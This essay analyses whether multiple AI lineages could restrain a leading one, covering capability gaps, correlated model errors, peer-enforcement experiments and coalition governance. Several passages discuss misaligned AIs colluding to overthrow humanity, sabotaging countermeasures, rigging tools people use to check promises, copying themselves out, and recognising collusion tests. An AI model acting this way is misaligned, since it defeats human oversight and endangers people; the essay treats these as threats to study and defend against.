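Mosk's study would become more informative with time. The thirteen organisations have only about four zero-days a month that attackers exploit before disclosure, so even a large fall is hard to distinguish from luck within six months. Over a full year, a halving would mean about 24 such cases instead of 48, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers would also have to record when attackers got models as good as the defenders'. If zero-day attacks kept falling after that, it would be the first real evidence that defence gains when both sides improve.

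Air cleaning can't be tested properly in a single building, because people who work in clean air still catch diseases at home, on buses and in bars. A trial would have to equip most shared indoor spaces in a number of randomly chosen towns and track ordinary flu and colds for several winters. It would be expensive, but flu and colds are common enough to give a clear result without waiting for a pandemic. The trial would also show whether people keep the equipment running after the novelty wears off.

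## Whether the other AIs will be strong and independent enough

Joint restraint and rapid defence both rely on AIs other than the attacker. These AIs must be close enough to it in ability to find the flaw, design the vaccine or win the fight, and must not go wrong at the same time. In July 2025, several researchers argued about both conditions in the comments under Kokotajlo's post on Buterin's essay.

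### How large a lead is too large

Kokotajlo accepts much of Buterin's case. He thinks a friendly superintelligence at a rival company could foil any particular plan of attack, such as a bioweapon, and get the countermeasures built in time. But he doubts such a rival would exist. In the *AI 2027* scenario as he imagines it, the leading companies spend 2028 absorbing their competitors, making deals with them or driving them out of business.

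A rival that survived might still be too far behind. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month gap is too much during an intelligence explosion, when AI does the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. The stronger AI could think of a strategy its rival had missed, or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI, one with the goals people intended. He thinks this is unlikely too, because he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to put even a company that started level with the leader more than three months behind.

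Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Suppose the leading AI needs three years to build enough factories and robots. A rival six months behind would reach the leader's starting abilities with two and a half years left to respond. But if the attack needs only a pathogen and an existing laboratory, it could be over before the rival catches up. So the lead that defenders can tolerate depends mostly on what an attack requires. Slow construction also delays the defenders, who need to install filters and sensors.

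Kokotajlo adds that surviving the first strike isn't enough. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

### The gaps in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the best public models from the three leading American developers were within about four months of one another. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169 and Google's scored 166, up from 157 for its early September model. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

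Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports, citing Epoch, that open-weight models trail closed ones by eight points on average, or about four months. At that rate of two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind in October. Fable 5.2 was about two and a half months ahead of the previous record and about four months ahead of Google's October model.

No developer leads at everything. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's Astra set a record in maths, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was still three points ahead in software engineering. This is mildly good news for a coalition, because its members could cover one another's weaknesses.

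Open-weight models matter because any defender can run them without a company's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures their lag as the time since a public closed model first had the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

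Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in computer security, which matters more for both attack and defence. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from the previous spring. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be closing.

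All these figures compare public models. If a leading company uses its best model privately for three months before releasing it, a rival that trails the public version by three months is six months behind.

### What a lag means for power

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model $L$ months behind another would have a horizon shorter by a factor of $2^{L/3.6}$. The longest horizon they report for a public model is 27 hours.

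| Lag | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours | Ratio if horizons doubled every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 10 |

If horizons measured power, whether the other AIs were three or six months behind the leader could decide a conflict. In the model of redundant AIs, with a collaboration cost of 0.5, four AIs that were three months behind could together stop the leader, but it would take eleven if they were six months behind.

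But doubling an AI's horizon doesn't necessarily double its power. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Going from ten hours to twenty might make an AI far more dangerous or hardly change how much harm it can do.

Individual horizons are also hard to measure. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress at the current pace. METR has since added harder tasks, which should help.

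Ordinary work is messier than the tasks in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If extrapolation inflates the leader's and the follower's horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. So a three-month lag may be a smaller gap on real work than the table suggests.

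Fighting a war or planning a takeover would also take judgement, and AI is weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the results useful. An AI with a long lead in coding could still make a serious blunder.

The number of AIs may matter as much as their skill. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running if they all used cheap models. Whoever has more chips can run more agents. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so China could have a model as good as the best American one and still run far fewer copies.

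For some purposes an AI only needs to be good enough, however far ahead the leader is. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which Epoch gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 the published security fixes for Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. Working alone, the model built attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, but it failed against Chrome. A lagging model can therefore be a serious attacker, and by the same reasoning it might be good enough to find and fix many of the flaws a stronger attacker would use.

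### Whether a small lead would stay small

Kokotajlo worries about an intelligence explosion, so today's gaps may be a poor guide to later ones. METR has studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding as being that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase.

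Suppose a rival is three months behind, and for the next year AIs double the leader's pace while the rival's stays the same. At the end of the year, the rival would need 15 months at its own pace to reach where the leader is then. If AIs double the rival's pace too, it stays three months behind, but those three months contain as much progress as six months do now (last column of the table).

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the process as a loop: better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The METR findings convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could slow the loop later. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more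 confident that an explosion would follow. A shortage of computing power would help the followers if it slowed the leader most, but it could instead favour whichever developer owned the most chips.

Outsiders can't easily check how large the lead is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions may be sensible if Anthropic is the most careful developer, but without that evidence other developers and the public can't judge whether anyone is still close enough to restrain it.

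### Models that make the same mistakes

Rivals of similar capability offer no protection if they fail together. Demski doubted that even hundreds or thousands of AI companies would provide real variety, since they would all train with similar methods and data. He added that when one AI's output gets into another's training data, the second can start to behave like the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. Random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. In another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Shared training doesn't explain all of this agreement, because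 some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

More accurate models made more similar errors. In the first collection, when two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. In the second collection, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Counting developers could therefore overstate the number of lineages.

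These shared errors also weaken mutual monitoring. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. If the firms had chosen independently, every firm would have rejected only about 0.3% of applicants. In the simulation, every firm rejected about 20%, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the real loss of independence is smaller than this suggests. The models were also from 2024 or earlier.

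*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Among human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If $k$ equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

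independent ones. With $r = 0.77$, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of them would ever be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Neither study measures how much one lineage turning against people raises the chance that others will too, which is the correlation that matters most. Lineages could share mistaken beliefs but have different goals, or share a flaw in their goals that no quiz would reveal. The survival arithmetic and the model of joint restraint both assume that lineages turn against people independently, and even a moderate correlation changes their results.

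Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of turning. If the AIs are independent and the strongest one turns, each of the others still has only a 5% chance of having turned. That chance rises to 24% if the correlation between AIs is 0.2. If the correlation is 0.77, it rises to 78%, and most of the coalition would probably have turned too.

Kokotajlo's hope that at least one developer succeeds in aligning its AI is just as sensitive to correlation. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of success, and treat the correlation as the probability that they all succeed or fail together.

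| Correlation | Chance that none of three developers succeeds | Chance that none of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.77 | 41% | 39% |

At the highest correlation, seven more developers are almost worthless. Making one of the first three really different would do more good.

### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

AIs that became misaligned separately might still cooperate. Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He suggests that armed forces could buy AI from several companies so that no single system runs every unit, but notes that this fails if all the systems are misaligned and collude.

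A commenter called GideonF objected that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of all future resources, since an equal split with the other AIs would give it only a third. Even if the AI were certain that the conspiracy would succeed and that it would get its third, the human offer would be better as long as the AI had at least a 42% chance of receiving what it was promised. With ten conspirators the threshold falls to 12.5%, so it may be hard to keep a large number of lineages with different goals in one conspiracy.

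Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal. The AI would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful, and would rig any tool it gave them for checking its promises.

Davidson thought that the AIs would have trouble trusting one another too. An AI that seizes power by lying and breaking the law has shown that its promises can't be trusted much, and revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. Humans can offer contracts under laws they mean to keep. A single informer could also expose the plot.

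Finnveden answered that the AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they wouldn't need to rely on promises. He also thought people would probably fail to make a generous offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson partly conceded this, but noted that only a few people would have to make the offer, and that an AI that wants little might accept a small one.

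Finnveden and Davidson also disagreed about whether humans could tell which AI was lying when one accused another. Finnveden expected the arguments to become too hard for people to judge. Davidson thought some evidence would still be clear, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

This dispute rests almost entirely on argument rather than evidence. AI systems can collude, but nobody knows how readily superintelligent ones would do so despite a good offer from humans. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, which makes it less safe to assume that people would notice a plot.

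### Testing for closeness and independence

Tests of public models can't show how close the rivals are, so an outside body would have to test the best internal model at every leading developer on the same day. It would have to repeat this every few months and publish at least the size of the gaps. Four or five developers staying within three months of the leader while AI took over more of the research would be encouraging. A gap that grew from one round to the next would be a warning, even if it was still small. The same body could track how much computing power each developer controls, since a model that matches the leader's but runs on a tenth of the chips would be much less useful as an ally.

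To measure independence, testers could give models from different lineages the same safety tests and count the failures they share. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 2,000 tests. They will share about five failures if their failures are independent, and about 78 if the correlation is 0.77. Some tests are harder for every model, so a few more than five would not be worrying. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors become more alike as models improve, so the trend matters too. If shared failures became rarer in more capable models, that would be good evidence against Demski's worry.

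Testers could also plant a known flaw in one developer's model and compare how often a copy of that model and a rival's model catch it. If the rival's model does no better, it adds little protection against that flaw.

Tests for collusion would be harder to interpret. An AI that reports a rival's offer to conspire may be loyal, or it may have recognised the test. Accepting the offer is much clearer evidence. If models from several developers accepted it, having more lineages would add little safety.

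## Whether peer enforcement can leave competition and variety intact

Strong and independent lineages could still fail to restrain one another, because somebody has to notice each breach, punish it even when doing so hurts them, and know when to stop. Nobody has seen AI lineages try to police one another this way. The human examples come from decades of laboratory experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums, and from fishing and farming communities that have done it for much longer.

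### When everyone depends on the least willing

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three aggregation rules on people. They expected free riding (benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it) to be rarest under the weakest-link rule, where players who hold back lower the result for everyone, including themselves. They expected it to be most common under best-shot, where one person's large contribution lets everyone else contribute less. The results strongly supported these predictions when players took turns. When players all chose at once, they only partly achieved the best outcome.

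This is more encouraging for small groups of rivals than for large ones. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, note that in the early experiments only pairs cooperated well, while groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest effort level. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who holds back, and players who expect that have little reason to try.

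Whether anyone knows how much effort is enough also matters. In an experiment in Vienna, students in groups of ten had 20 tokens each, and everyone lost €15 if the group missed its target. In the weakest-link version, every member had to give at least the required number of tokens, while in the additive version only the total counted. Some groups knew that the target was 15 tokens per person, but others knew only that it was between 10 and 20. The students played once in silence, then again in new groups after making nonbinding pledges about how much they would give.

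| Version | Chance of success without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known target | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, uncertain target | 2% | 15% |
| Additive, known target | 30% | 60% |
| Additive, uncertain target | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty did the most harm where one member could make the whole group fail. Only 5% of players in the uncertain weakest-link version gave nothing after the pledges, but at that rate about 40% of groups of ten would contain at least one such player. Under the additive rule, the other members could make up for the missing contribution.

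Pledges helped because most players roughly kept them. In earlier experiments with a similar additive game, players gave only about half of what they pledged, and uncertainty wrecked cooperation there too.

Nobody knows how much caution advanced AI requires, so lineages would be playing the uncertain version of the game. They could agree on a specific number, such as a limit on computing power, to give everyone something to match. But the number would be a guess, so they might all respect it and still do too little.

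### Refusing to deal with the careless

Riedl and colleagues found a way to make large groups succeed. In their game, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each of 30 rounds and earned

$$20 \times \text{lowest effort in the group} - 10 \times \text{own effort} + 60$$

If everyone chose 7, each player earned 130 points, but someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only 10. In fixed groups of 24, the average effort was 1.8.

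Other groups of 24 could choose their partners. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their own partners, but having fewer partners also reduced earnings. The average effort rose to 6.8. Only three groups of 24 played each version, but in groups of eight, choosing partners similarly raised the average from 4.0 to 6.9.

Players achieved this by shunning those who made little effort. In the groups of eight, when a player's lowest-effort partner worked less hard than the player did, the player dropped that partner 38.5% of the time. Players almost never dropped a partner who worked at least as hard as they did. Roughly three-quarters of the shunned low-effort players worked harder two rounds later than they had before. Shunning someone cost a player money in the short run about half the time, but it soon became unnecessary. From round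 11 onwards, at least 97% of the possible partnerships in the groups of 24 were active. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that free choice of partners helps even when exclusion has no material effect on the person excluded.

So equals can enforce a high standard with nobody above them, at least in this game. But shunning both punishes the offender and stops the offender's low effort from affecting the person who shuns them, so it is also a form of containment, like the inner dyke in Brooks's island example. A company can disconnect its network from a careless partner, but that won't protect it from a pathogen the partner releases. For dangers of that kind, lineages are in the same position as players in the fixed group, where effort collapsed.

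Milder discipline may sometimes be enough. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, found that groups coordinated better when members bargained over how to divide their earnings than when they split the earnings equally.

### Talk, fines and local rules

Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize for her work on how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the basic laboratory version of this problem, in which players divide their time between a job at a fixed wage and harvesting a shared resource. A little harvesting pays better than the job, but if the group harvests too much, everyone earns less than they would have in wages.

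*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only punish one another, and groups that talked once and could then punish. It concluded that self-governance is possible. Ostrom later worked on an experiment that used a computer-simulated resource. According to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), talking led to lasting improvement, while fines that were costly to impose didn't improve the harvest.

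Talk seems to work less well when each player can do more damage. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) reports that groups in games of this type got nearly 100% of the best possible return when each player could take only a little, but about 60% when each could take more. Powerful AI lineages would be closer to the second case.

These games are also additive. One greedy fisher reduces the catch by a limited amount, and the others have time to respond. Peer sanctions therefore have their best record in the kind of world that conversion would create. They may be most useful for keeping order there once filters, secure software and other defences have removed the threat of sudden ruin.

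Outside the laboratory, central control has often done worse than the users' own rules. Ostrom describes how many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but governments couldn't afford to monitor the resources, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. In a study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers who had built their own from mud, rock and sticks got better harvests than those using concrete and iron systems that national agencies had built. Ostrom still wanted larger bodies to settle disputes and watch how the local ones perform. She called this arrangement, in which many authorities overlap and none directs the rest, polycentric governance.

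### Helping the weakest member

If a member falls below the standard because it is poor, punishing it makes things worse. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) studies when richer members should give a poorer one money and when they should do the work for it.

Such aid can be in the giver's own interest. Suppose two lineages have resources of 8 and 2, and each wants to maximise its private spending multiplied by their shared safety, which equals the smaller of their two safety budgets. Each would like to spend half its resources on safety, so the poorer one spends 1. The richer one gains nothing by spending more than that, so it also spends 1 and scores $7 \times 1 = 7$. If it first gives away 1.33, the poorer lineage has 3.33 and spends 1.67 on safety. The richer one matches this and has 5 left, so its score rises to $5 \times 1.67 \approx 8.3$. The poorer lineage's score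 rises from 1 to 2.8.

In *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) compared two ways for a richer player to help a poorer one provide a shared good, which were giving them money and contributing directly on their behalf. Pairs of students in New Zealand started with unequal shares of ten units of experimental money. In theory, both kinds of help should have worked equally well, but giving money worked better when the players started with 6.25 and 3.75 units, and contributing directly worked better when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. The pairs generally still provided too little of the shared good.

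Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, point out that direct contributions basically turn a weakest-link problem into an additive one, because a strong member can add effort wherever it is lacking. Aid can therefore make this change without any new technology. They also find that when members differ, no coalition that raises the standard above what they would do anyway is stable without payments between them, though well-designed payments can make one stable.

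When Lei and colleagues let the richer players choose, those players preferred to contribute directly, even where giving money would have served them better. If AI developers did the same, weaker lineages would run on stronger ones' security systems. That would raise the minimum standard but make the lineages more alike and more likely to fail together. Money would leave the weaker lineages freer to use their own methods. Neither kind of aid would help with a destroyer, which has the resources for safety but doesn't want it.

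### How AI lineages differ from students

Every participant in these experiments earned more if the group succeeded, so the experiments did not test whether a group could stop a member that wanted everyone to lose.

The players also learned from failure, which is impossible when a danger ruins everyone the first time. In the first round of the partner-choice game, about a third of the players in the groups of 24 made less than a full effort. Near the end, when nobody could punish low effort any more, at least one player cut their effort in six of the ten groups of eight. A lineage about to become too strong to restrain is in a similar position, because others will soon be unable to punish it.

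AIs might be better than students at keeping promises. Bostrom has suggested that advanced minds could use mind-scanning to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance. Reliable pledges would remove the problem that ruined cooperation in the experiments before the one in Vienna. But in Vienna, most weakest-link groups still failed when the target was uncertain, even though their members largely kept their word.

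Small groups coordinate far more easily than large ones, but the model of redundant AIs suggests that it takes many lineages to overpower a strong attacker. Five leading developers might find it easy to agree on a rule but be unable to enforce it against the strongest of them.

### Forbidden acts and forbidden values

A coalition that can enforce rules also has to decide what to forbid. It could ban acts that would ruin everyone, such as releasing a pathogen, and preparations for them. Or it could ban lineages whose values it considers dangerous. The second kind of rule is tempting because nobody may see a destructive act until it is too late to stop it.

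It would also suppress many harmless lineages. Suppose a test of values flags 99% of destroyers and 1% of other lineages. If one lineage in a million is a destroyer, the test flags about 10,000 innocent lineages for every destroyer it catches. If one in a hundred is a destroyer, half of the flagged lineages are innocent. A flag could justify closer inspection at either rate, but only the higher rate comes close to justifying force, and force would still destroy as many innocent lineages as guilty ones.

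The boundary between destruction and an unpopular way of life isn't always clear. Forethought describes a destructive space race as wasteful "by the lights of most people's value systems". Vacuum decay would end every lineage's plans, but whether a race wastes resources depends on what one wants them for. A lineage that valued rapid expansion would think slower lineages were wasting resources. If the majority can call a use of resources destructive because it dislikes the result, it can extend a ban on destruction to almost any rival.

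### When monitors become rulers

In the partner-choice game, players could see each other's effort as a number, and each decided separately whom to shun. Real monitors would have to decide what counts as careless, and they might agree to act together.

A group that acts together can be far less tolerant than its members are individually. Suppose ten established lineages each have a 10% chance, independently, of refusing to deal with a newcomer. If each decides for itself, the newcomer will have nine partners on average, and the chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion. If they agree to shun any lineage that one of them shuns, tolerance follows the weakest-link rule: the least tolerant member decides for everyone, and the newcomer is shut out 65% of the time.

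Existing members also have a reason to make entry harder. Each can vote for rules it already meets without giving anything up. An inspection that uses 5 units of resources takes 0.5% from a lineage with 1,000 units and 25% from one with 20, so even a rule proposed sincerely for safety may mainly keep out small competitors.

Elections don't fully prevent this. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect a leader who decided what everyone contributed. This usually solved the free-rider problem, because voters chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who didn't demand full contributions from everybody. But sometimes a bare majority used the leader's power to free-ride on the rest.

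A coalition also cannot avoid the problem by staying weak, because any coalition able to restrain its strongest member can easily crush its weakest. In the earlier example of four AIs, perfect cooperation gives the three weaker ones a combined 15 against the strongest one's 10, but it would also give the three stronger ones a combined 21 against the weakest one's 4.

Suppression doesn't require a central organization. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, he says that one could arise from a moral code that spread everywhere and told its followers to favour one another. There would be no ruler, but a lineage that rejected the code might find no one willing to trade with it or defend it. A coalition of monitors becomes a central suppressor in practice once a condemned lineage has nowhere else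 to go and members no longer dare to refuse when told to punish it.

### Losing without being attacked

Suppose the coalition avoids all this and bans only destruction. A lineage can still lose almost everything by growing slowly. If two lineages start with equal shares of the world's resources, and one grows 5% per period and the other 3%, the slower one's share after $t$ periods is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1.05/1.03)^t}$$

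The slower lineage's share of total wealth is 28% after 50 periods, 13% after 100 and 2% after 200. Nobody has attacked it, and after 200 periods it is about 370 times as rich as when it began.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that this would still be a disaster if the faster lineage had no worthwhile life. He imagines computer copies of human minds that contract out more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nobody conscious is left. In another scenario, minds stay conscious but do only dull, useful work, because those that spend time on love, music or jokes fall behind. He presents both outcomes as possibilities rather than predictions, and argues that past progress gives little reassurance that competition won't favour such beings.

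Bostrom rejects preventing such beings from arising, since that might require a society in which nobody could experiment or change. He would prefer to tax the activities that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidise the lives themselves. When the two lineages in the example are the same size, moving a fifth of the faster one's growth to the slower one lets both grow at 4% and remain equal in size.

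A tax, however, slows the growth of those who pay it. If the two lineages adopt this arrangement while a third, equally large at the start, stays out and grows at 5%, the pair's combined share falls from 67% to 23% after 200 periods. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of selection, because otherwise the powers that cared least about anything but growth would outgrow the rest.

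### Protecting slower lineages

Secure property rights would let a slower lineage keep what it has, and they matter most for resources that nobody owns yet. If lineages divided the reachable galaxies equally at the start, each would keep its share however fast its neighbours developed theirs. An auction would protect slower lineages only if it happened early. In the two-lineage example, if both bid everything they had, the slower one could afford 28% of the galaxies in an auction held after 50 periods but only 2% in one held after 200.

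Trade could also help, since a slower lineage might buy a stake in the faster one's businesses and earn the same return. It would still fall behind if it spent more of its income on art or leisure, but it would have chosen that spending and enjoyed it.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets would be enough. Powerful lineages may rob weaker ones, or get governments to change the law in their favour. Members of a slower lineage, or their descendants, may come to prefer the faster way of life. And if a million people all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, each may leave it to the others to pay.

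Lineages could also agree to limit growth. Whatever their views of a good life, they have a reason to do so, because unequal growth eventually destroys peer enforcement. If ten lineages start equal, and one grows at 5% per period while the other nine grow at 3%, the fast one is stronger than the other nine combined after 115 periods. A cap on any lineage's share of computing power would prevent this, much like Brin's plan to have large AIs split. Rivals could check compliance by counting chips, but they would have to enforce the cap well before period 115. The cap also wouldn't fully stop displacement, since a hundred fast lineages could stay below it and together crowd out the slow ones.

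Property rights and growth caps need enforcement against everyone, including those who never agreed to them. If a coalition could reliably provide this, Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. But he also says a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbs its inhabitants' lives, which leaves the practical question of whether it would stay minimal.

### Telling a limited regime from a suppressor

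Every lineage must stay bound by a ban on weapons that could kill everyone, and accept inspections for them, because the lineage most eager to leave may be the one building them. Lineages can have the right to leave all of the coalition's other arrangements, including its trade agreements, shared standards and fees. Outsiders could check whether this right and a few others exist in practice.

| Right | What to check | Warning sign |
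|---|---|---|
| Exit | Whether lineages that leave keep their property and find partners | Members punish anyone who deals with them |
| Entry | How many newcomers apply, how many get in and what it costs them | The cost rises although the danger hasn't |
| Appeal | How often an independent panel overturns a punishment | It never does, or the accusers choose the panel |
| Refusal | Whether members ever decline to join in a punishment | Those who decline become the next targets |
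| Limited scope | What share of punishments are for acts that could ruin others | A growing share are for values or commercial success |

These records could mislead if lineages with unusual values expected to fail and so never applied. Testers could therefore send the coalition pairs of applicants with equally good safety records, one with popular aims and the other with strange but harmless ones. Researchers test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending them matching CVs under different names. If the strange applicants failed more often, the coalition would be judging values, regardless of its written rules.

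Testers could also arrange for the strongest member and a weak one to commit the same minor breach. If the coalition punished only the weak one, it would be limiting variety without restraining the member most able to ruin everyone.
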